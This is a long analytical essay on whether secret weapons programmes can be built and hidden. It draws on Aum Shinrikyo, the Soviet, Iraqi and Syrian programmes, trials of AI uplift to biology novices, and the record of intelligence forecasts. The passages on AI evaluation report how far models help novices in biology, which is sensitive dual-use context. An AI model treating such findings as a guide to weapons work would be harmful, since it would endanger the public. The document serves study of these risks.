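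The sect's chemists did better. Their sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But the sect's sarin plant, usually said to have cost about $30 million, never worked as planned. Accidents injured members, and the sarin they made for the subway attack was rushed and impure.

Aum's record therefore supports both sides. Money, degrees and several years of effort did not make up for inexperience in biology. In chemistry, where the sect had a more capable specialist, even a poor product killed people, although far fewer than its leaders intended. The standards used for state arsenals are a poor measure of terrorists' success, because they would count the subway attack as a failure.

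### Why state biological programmes struggled

States with far more people and money than Aum had some of the same problems. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several programmes and concluded that management mattered as much as knowledge. Team members have to share what they learn, which they can do only if they stay in their jobs, talk to one another and report failures honestly.

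The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had decades of experience, but its security rules often kept researchers and production staff from talking to each other. When production of an anthrax weapon moved to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to make it work, even though experienced people came with the documents. Iraq's smaller programme filled bombs and missile warheads before the 1991 war, but they were crude and it is doubtful how effective they would have been.

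Kathleen Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, found the same dependence on craft in open science. She talked to the American researchers who announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and learned that the experiment relied on laboratory skills that the published paper did not convey. Many commentators had taken the announcement to mean that almost anyone would soon be able to do the same.

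These studies suggest that the second and third premises are in tension. A programme that divides its staff into sealed compartments, recruits only people it trusts and avoids outside experts is harder to discover, but it also learns more slowly. The argument that secrecy is futile depends on building and hiding being separate tasks, but in these programmes hiding the work slowed it.

### What AI adds on paper

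Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might loosen this constraint. A novice can ask a model why an experiment failed and get an answer at once, without revealing anything to a colleague. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Because such scores don't show what a beginner could do with a model's help, researchers run "uplift" trials, in which some people work with AI and others without.

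The clearest gains from AI are on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, some for up to 13 hours. One group had access to several models, while the other had only the internet. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. On some tests these novices matched or beat experts, although many of them seemed to use the models badly.

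Earlier trials asked people for plans instead of answers, and found that AI models helped much less. RAND, an American research organisation, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with an LLM and some with only the internet. Its assessors found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The models dated from the summer of 2023. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which could have been chance. Both trials are too old to show how much current models help.

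In a more recent trial, the developers of a model called Beam gave 20 novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had no group without a model, so it could show only whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, and one extreme result made even that uncertain. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

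### What AI adds at the bench

Only a few trials have put novices in a real laboratory. In a pilot at Los Alamos, some beginners could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while others could use only the internet. Both groups were asked to carry out a common but complex biological procedure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that the study was too small for statistically significant results.

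Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the largest trial between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher except for safety training.

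The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

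The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts by 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 47 specialists were also too high, at 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

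Other measures point to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is also consistent with no effect.

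### Bad hands or bad advice

More than half of the trial's group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a classic example of tacit knowledge. The work depends on clean technique and on seeing whether the cells look healthy, and scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos are public and free, and they seem to convey some of the skill that papers leave out. These results complicate the conclusion that AI can explain biology but cannot teach manual skill.

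The participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where they had to work out which fragments and supplies to use. This knowledge is largely explicit, and the models often got it wrong. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices could not tell good advice from bad. Confidence in the models' usefulness fell among participants who had them and rose among those who did not.

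In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models did better. Bad advice was therefore a barrier as well as missing tacit knowledge, and that barrier has already shrunk. But the comparison between older and newer models covered only their advice, and nobody has shown that a new group of novices would succeed with the better advice.

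Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. The cell culture results support this argument, but the completion figures do not, since only nine of 153 people managed even the three core tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

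The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they worked alone for eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas a determined group could spend years on the work and divide it among several people.

### What the developers conclude

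AI companies now publish their own judgements about these risks in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Mythos 5.1 model met the first threshold but not the second.

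This sounds more alarming than the Active Site results, but the two are compatible. Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial. CB-1 also concerns what a model could do for someone with some technical background. In addition, a company deciding on safeguards before release has good reason to assume the worse case. The finding is a precautionary judgement, not a measurement of what novices achieve in the lab.

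It is harder to show with evidence that a model falls below the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment, urged the company to develop new tests for that threshold, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

OpenAI has begun to test how much of a laboratory workflow a model can carry out by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra that used harmless organisms in a simulation. A simulation leaves out spills, contamination and faulty equipment, and much of an experienced technician's skill lies in handling these problems. But if automated laboratories come to do more of the physical work, machines will replace some of that skill, as they did with PCR,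 and access to the machines will matter more than practice.

Anthropic said its judgement on the second threshold was much less clear for Mythos 5, an earlier model, than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The laboratory trials offer little evidence about such help because their participants were beginners. Neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the Active Site trial tested people like Aum's biologists, who had some training, their own laboratory and years to try again.

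## What a secret programme leaves to be seen

A group with the idea and the skill still needs somewhere to build, and building leaves traces. The third premise, that the builders can hide the work, fails only if outsiders notice these traces and understand them in time to act.

### Kinds of signature

Observers can look for seven kinds of signature:

- Materials that escape from a site or stay behind in the soil, like the strontium in the lakes near Mayak.
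- Plant, meaning the buildings and their layout, fences and roads.
- Energy, both the electricity a site draws and the heat it gives off.
- Purchases of equipment or supplies in unusual kinds or amounts.
- People, such as specialists who travel to places where they have no obvious business.
- Tests, which may leave fallout or need a visible test range.
- Changes in publication, such as the gap Flyorov noticed in American physics journals.

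Nearly all of these can have innocent explanations. A signature shows that something is there, but often not what it is for.

Builders can avoid some signatures, but not those that come from the technology's physical requirements. A programme is therefore about as easy to detect as its largest unavoidable signature. For nuclear weapons, that signature comes from making the fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that this work produces detectable emissions or needs large plants, whereas a state can assemble the weapon itself in small laboratories. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. But gas centrifuges are small, so a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than older kinds of enrichment plant.

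Biological weapons have no equivalent of the enrichment plant. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, notes that the laboratories and fermenters they require also serve medicine, dairies and breweries, and that the buildings have few distinctive features on the outside. The Bacchus team therefore wanted to know whether anyone would notice a small germ plant. For advanced AI, the most likely equivalent of the enrichment plant is the chips and electricity that large data centres need.

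### Iraq's wartime method

In 1991 international inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large uranium enrichment programme that foreign intelligence agencies had missed. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, estimates that the weapons effort employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers between 1981 and 1991, and that its total value might be $5 billion to $10 billion.

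Iraq's weapons programme relied mainly on electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to separate the two forms of uranium. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project and abandoned it soon after the war. Iraqi scientists took it up in 1982, the year after Israel bombed their reactor. They started from unclassified Manhattan Project documents that anyone could read, but Iraq's engineers still had to build several generations of prototypes.

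Parts of the programme were visible to outsiders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear sites, regularly inspected reactors at Tuwaitha, where Iraq developed the prototypes. But its safeguards covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, so they did not extend to the other buildings. The agency could call for a special inspection but had never done so, and there is no record of any government asking it to call for one in Iraq.

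The production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had its own large substation and two buildings full of transformers. During the 1991 war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Then an American aircraft that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people removing equipment from it. This reaction convinced the Americans that the site was important. Bombers destroyed it, along with an identical site in the north, before anyone outside Iraq had worked out what the two sites were for.

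Analysts had good reason to think that such a plant would be conspicuous. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had always assumed they would detect early on any technology that was so large and used so much power. But American and Russian experts believed that nobody would choose an obsolete method. Analysts were right that the signature would be large, but they were not looking for it. Davis and Kay report that some specialists found the truth hard to believe even after inspectors began to uncover it.

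Purchases gave little warning either, because any research laboratory could buy the components without special permission. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have made someone suspicious. Iraqi officials told the inspectors, however, that they had rejected another enrichment method partly because buying the supplies for it would attract international attention.

Inspections and a defector's account exposed the programme. The ceasefire gave the United Nations the right to inspect any site in Iraq, and the first team concluded that Tarmiya's layout did not fit a centrifuge or missile plant. During that team's visit, a man fled Iraq and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. In late June, Iraqi security men shot at inspectors who were photographing a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving a military compound with equipment from the programme.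 Under heavy pressure from the United Nations, Iraq then declared its enrichment work.

Iraq still denied trying to build a bomb. In September another team found records that proved otherwise, some of them in a building across the street from hotels the inspectors had used for months. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a Pentagon official credited the find to a tip from a defector, one of at least three who had fled since the war.

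Iraq had kept the enrichment work secret for about nine years and, according to the introduction to Davis and Kay's article, was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. That forecast is only valid if the plant would have worked. Only 8 of the 70 separators planned for its main hall were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have got them all to perform as designed.

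### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union hid a larger programme for much longer. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates its beginning to about 1928. A second generation, which used genetic engineering, began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. According to Smithson, the later programme had 40 to 50 facilities and employed about 65,000 people. Nearly half worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines.

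Western agencies had suspected something for decades. Captured German files identified Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, as a test site for biological weapons, and overhead pictures from 1957 showed what looked like a military facility there. But a 1965 American report stopped short of calling it a biological test site, because the visible test grids were small and unlike those at American proving grounds, and people lived on another island three miles away. The analysts were judging a Soviet site by American practice, as the Los Alamos scientists later did with Mayak. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the island only as a "candidate".

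In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Within a year the Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most important was a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit infection from food or through a cut. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story after the American government publicly challenged it in 1982. The leak was strong evidence about one institute but could not show how many others there were.

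Analysts also studied what Soviet biologists published. In a declassified assessment, the CIA inferred, partly from published biotechnology research, that the Soviets might have carried out limited tests of new agents as early as 1981. Other reviews of the literature led American analysts to agree, correctly, that the Soviet Union was trying to genetically engineer pathogens. Doug MacEachin, who was in charge of arms control at the CIA, said these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence.

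In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. Until then, according to Smithson, British and American officials had believed that countries with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents that show the Soviet leadership continued to deny the programme's existence. From 1991 the leadership did let British and American experts visit some facilities, where they saw explosive test chambers and far stricter containment than the work their hosts described would have needed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, supplied much more detail that year.

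The Soviet state could keep its programme secret even with 65,000 people working on it. No senior insider reached the West in the first 17 years of the programme's second generation, largely because the state controlled travel and could punish anyone who talked. The workforce figure rests on testimony because, as Zilinskas points out, the official documents are still secret. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the top decisions were made. The CIA and the Pentagon thought Alibek exaggerated how much the programme produced, but later visitors to the plants were astonished by their capacity.

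Iraq's biological programme suggests that Soviet secrecy was only part of the difficulty. Smithson estimates that the programme employed about 500 people. United Nations inspectors had far greater rights of access in Iraq than any foreigner had in the Soviet Union, and some of them suspected from the first biological inspection in 1991 that the Iraqis were lying. It still took them until 1995 to collect enough evidence to make Iraq admit producing biological agents.

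### The building near the Euphrates

In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials explained how they had identified a secret Syrian reactor. Their earliest clues were contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials. They had information about these contacts by 2001, and later thought the contacts had probably begun in 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably about nuclear work, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

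In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite pictures of the area and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates, at a place the Americans called al-Kibar. The outside was already complete, and they could see nothing that identified the building as a reactor. They looked in particular for a cooling system, heavy ventilation and a large electricity supply, and saw none.

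In the spring of 2007, the Americans obtained dozens of photographs that someone had taken with a handheld camera, inside and outside the building, during construction. Analysts matched the doors, windows and holes in the walls to the satellite pictures, which proved that both showed the same building. The interior closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The officials would not say who had taken the photographs or which country had obtained them.

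Syria probably started construction in 2001, and the reactor was weeks or months from being able to run when Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. The officials did not disclose what it cost or how many people worked on it. A running reactor gives off a great deal of heat, which satellites with infrared sensors may detect. That heat would have been the largest signature in this case, but it would have appeared only after the reactor was finished.

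The officials distinguished what they had seen from what they inferred. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor. At the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They believed it was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. But they had found no work on a bomb and no plant in the area to extract the plutonium, and they told reporters nothing about where Syria would have got the uranium fuel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was worded less cautiously, citing "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

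The IAEA took much longer to reach a firm conclusion. Its inspectors visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from the bombs (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*). In 2011 the agency judged it "very likely" that the building had been a reactor, but it could not say what three other suspect sites were for (IAEA, 2012).

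Inspectors found the fuel only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In August 2026 they visited the reactor site and a second location that the new Syrian authorities had pointed out. The agency then reported finding about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* (2026). The head of the agency said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). American intelligence had therefore been right about the reactor in 2007, but inspectors did not find the uranium metal for another 19 years.

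### Sensors, people and inspectors

Satellite and aerial photographs alone did not expose any of these programmes. They showed Tarmiya, al-Kibar and Vozrozhdeniye Island, but the builders had hidden the purpose of these sites much better than the sites themselves, and analysts could not be sure what they were looking at.

In each case the purpose became clear only when someone who had been inside talked or took pictures. The decisive evidence was Pasechnik's account for the Soviet programme and the handheld photographs for Syria's. In Iraq the defectors helped, but inspectors on the ground were needed to prove their claims, and the inspectors were there only because Iraq had lost a war. Sensors were most useful once analysts knew what to look for, as in confirming where the Syrian photographs were taken.

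If the test is whether outsiders discovered the programme in time, the third premise failed in Syria, where Israel destroyed the reactor before it could run. It held in the Soviet Union, which had biological weapons for decades before outsiders learned the scale of the effort. Iraq is harder to classify because inspectors found its programme before it succeeded, but might not have found it for years if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

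The size of a programme's workforce is a poor guide to how long it will stay secret. The largest of the three programmes stayed hidden longest. Its germ factories looked like other factories, which fits the idea that secrecy depends mostly on the most conspicuous sign a programme cannot hide. But Iraq's magnets needed a huge plant with an enormous power supply, and analysts misread that too. A conspicuous sign helps only observers who think the technology is worth looking for.

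All three programmes belonged to states, and all three eventually came to light, so they cannot show what share of secret programmes escape discovery.

### A model of the contest

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to explore how AI might change a state's chances of building a nuclear weapon unseen. They compare two made-up scores. P measures technologies that help a state do this, such as AI models and 3D printing. D measures technologies that help others detect it, such as satellites and environmental sampling. P − D shows which side is ahead. They set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, because most experts think those trying to detect a weapons programme currently have the advantage.

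Over the next ten years P grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose technology for their own reasons. D rises only in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. The chance of detecting a secret programme is about even when the scores are equal and never falls below 10 per cent. States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years on average. The expected number of undetected programmes, R, is that rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over the decade. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

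The three AI scenarios differ only in how fast P grows. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments make three much larger improvements in detection, in years one, three and six. In another variant, up to four times as many states try once the proliferators are far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | More attempts | Moonshot and more attempts |
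|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progresses slowly or moderately. If it progresses very fast, they think controls on the technology or efforts to reduce states' desire for the bomb would achieve more.

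The model is meant to structure the problem, not to forecast, and its numbers should not be read as real probabilities. A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most. Here the result depends mainly on when P overtakes D. With ordinary detection, the chance of catching a programme is about 98 per cent when the detectors are 10 points ahead and only about 12 per cent when they are 10 points behind. Because the chance of detection falls so sharply around the crossover, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of years left after it.

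This makes the most encouraging result, the close-to-zero risk in the Limited AI scenario with the moonshot, fragile. The moonshot raises D to 82, and P reaches about 80 when the ten years end. By the model's formula, P would overtake D about four months later, so the risk is close to zero largely because the simulation stops at ten years.

Allison and Herzog also seem to overstate how much the risk depends on the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent.

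Allison and Herzog's assumptions about the real world are also open to question. To support their rate of 0.05 attempts a year, they count four secret nuclear efforts discovered since 1991, including Iraq's and Syria's, and leave out the two that began before then. But the number of undiscovered attempts cannot be known from the discovered ones. They also assume that states can readily put new technology to use. They cite Montgomery, who argues that weak institutions and a lack of tacit knowledge have slowed nuclear programmes before and may do so again. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that states will have people who know how to use it.

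The single score for detection leaves out much of what happened in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Syria. The moonshot consists mostly of better sensors and better analysis of their data, but in two of those cases a defector or a set of photographs settled the matter. A sharper satellite picture of al-Kibar might not have revealed what was inside the building.

The model also counts each attempt as caught or missed based on the balance when the attempt begins. Foreign agencies missed all three historical programmes for years before finding them, and the consequences depended on how far the builders had got by then.

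## How agencies estimate, and how often they have been right

Analysts assessing a foreign programme usually have to judge whether the country could build the weapon, whether it intends to, whether it has begun, and when it will finish. Good evidence on one of these questions may be little help with the others. When American officials described the Syrian reactor in 2008, for example, they were confident about what the building was but much less sure what Syria wanted it for.

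Reconstruction exercises help agencies judge only whether a country could design a weapon. The Livermore physicists' work gave the CIA a reason to think that many countries could design a bomb, but an analyst could not have learned from it whether Sweden had decided to build one or when it would finish.

Intentions are especially hard to judge because a country's own leaders may not know whether they want nuclear weapons, or how soon, as nuclear security researcher Alex Bollfrass points out in Good Authority. According to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of Cold War intelligence assessments, India began work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive in 1964 and shut the project the same year. It formally restarted the project in 1972, tested a device in 1974 and decided to build an arsenal only in 1989, so in 1965 there was no settled intention for foreign agencies to discover.

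In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, oversees national intelligence estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010), officials first send the agencies terms of reference that define the main issues, and one or more analysts then write a draft.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

After 1945 few American officials doubted that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, so they argued mainly about when it would have one. According to *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014), General Groves thought the Soviets would need 20 years, partly because he had a low opinion of their industry, and Truman thought they would never manage it. The CIA's forecasts came from its Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE). *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reconstructs that office's record from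 declassified papers. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Scientists of the Franck Report | Within a few years |
| September 1945 | Henry Stimson | In 4 to 20 years (1949 to 1965) |
| October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | ORE | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
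| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |

The scientists came closest, though their estimate of "a few years" was vague. Stimson's range included the right year, but it was so wide that it was almost certain to. Steury remarks that the professional analysts' projections became more precise but less accurate over time, because each revision gave more weight to 1953.

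The CIA's July 1948 memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". It also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

American aircraft picked up fallout from the Soviet test, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, according to the National Security Archive, a paper by ORE still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet officials, who had hoped to keep the test secret, now tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947.

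### Why the CIA was wrong

ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had expected to follow the Soviet programme mainly through published papers. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing nuclear physics openly when the war began, and by March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts therefore tried to infer progress from the size of Soviet industry and the supply of uranium.

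The analysts filled gaps in their knowledge of the Soviet program with American experience, a habit intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb two years and seven months after that. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test.

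Steury blames this American timetable for much of the failure. It did not account for captured German scientists, espionage or the Soviets' knowledge that a bomb could be made. In July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, ORE still denied that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. Yet the timetable's earliest date was only about four months too late. The larger error, the "most probable" date of 1953, came from what the analysts believed about uranium.

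Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore. The United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts assumed these measures were working. By 1946, however, the Soviets were mining poor but usable deposits in the Urals.

ORE had evidence that should have made it less confident. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Only a nuclear programme had a use for that much calcium of that purity, and wartime aerial photographs of the works supported the engineer's figures.

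In their report of June 1947, the analysts noted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They could have concluded that the reserve estimate was wrong, but they trusted the geology more than the source in the factory. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, later attributed this to hubris. Steury suggests that people trained in the sciences may have been uncomfortable with reports from agents.

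A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained to the director of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", referring to the geological reasoning. ORE had also paid little attention to the Soviet bomb, devoting none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 to the subject. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton's book on nuclear intelligence attributes the failure to organisation. Groves had run a highly centralised effort against the German programme, but nobody had comparable authority over the work on the Soviet one.

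Steury, who was on the CIA's history staff, also thinks the analysts neglected what the Soviets could learn from open American sources such as the Smyth Report. Soviet open sources had limits even when analysts used them. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes an analysis based partly on a "fairly extensive" technical literature, most of which was out of date within a year or two.

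### Which country would be next

The first national intelligence estimate on the spread of nuclear weapons appeared in June 1957. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) reproduces it with its successors. The analysts thought up to ten countries could produce at least a few weapons, and were nearly certain that a growing number would do so within a decade. They gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and thought Sweden was likely to build one. They did not know that France had already made the basic decisions to do so.

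The suspicion of Sweden was reasonable, because its military ran a secret weapons research programme, although the country never built a bomb. The next estimate repeated the warning in 1958, and staff at the American embassy in Stockholm disagreed about it. The economics counsellor thought the estimate exaggerated Swedish potential, while the Army attaché broadly accepted it.

The estimates for France and China were better, but unevenly so. In 1960 the analysts wrote that China had "almost certainly" started a programme, but they still thought the Soviet Union might be helping, although Moscow had already withdrawn its assistance. Naval intelligence dissented on this point and was right. By 1963 the agencies had reversed their general forecast of 1957 and expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

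Five days after China tested its first bomb in October 1964, an estimate gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within the next few years. The estimate was right that India would move toward nuclear weapons, but it expected this too soon. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* adds that the agencies correctly thought Japan and West Germany were unlikely to build a bomb.

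The agencies did worse with Israel. A CIA paper of December 1964 said that Israel had "probably decided" against nuclear weapons. An estimate of January 1966 called Israel a serious contender for nuclear weapons but concluded that it had not yet produced any. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967.

### Three ways of keeping score

Miller (2021) checked American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from these years and found that close to 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, 54 of the 253 assessments were too vague to test because they used words such as "could" or "might". Most of the remaining 199 were forecasts for the following ten years. Miller counted an assessment as correct if the analysts gave an event more than even odds and it happened,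 or less than even odds and it did not.

The share of assessments that were correct rose from 38.9 per cent in 1957 to 91.7 per cent in 1960. Most countries do not seek nuclear weapons, so an analyst could score well by always predicting that a country would not. The last column of the table below, calculated from Miller's figures, shows how accurate that rule would have been.

| Period | Testable assessments | Correct | Correct if analysts had always said no |
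|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 58% |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 64% |

The agencies did worse than this mechanical rule in the 1950s and considerably better in the 1960s. They also became better judges of their own certainty. Of the events they treated as certain in the early estimates, 43 per cent happened, compared with 94 per cent in the later ones.

Miller credits the improvement to learning from the early failures and tests several other explanations. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, before President Kennedy gave proliferation more attention following a January 1961 review of the agencies' delay in detecting Israel's programme. Corona, the first American spy satellite system, began work in 1959, but it mostly photographed countries other than those for which estimates improved, and a photograph of a reactor does not show what a government means to do with it. The sample is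 narrower than the total of 199 assessments suggests, because the agencies assessed the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the assessments.

In their 2006 conference paper *Misunderestimation*, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that, in Montgomery's later research, the United States overestimated nine of 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery mainly blames existing policy, since warnings tended to become more ominous as relations with a country worsened.

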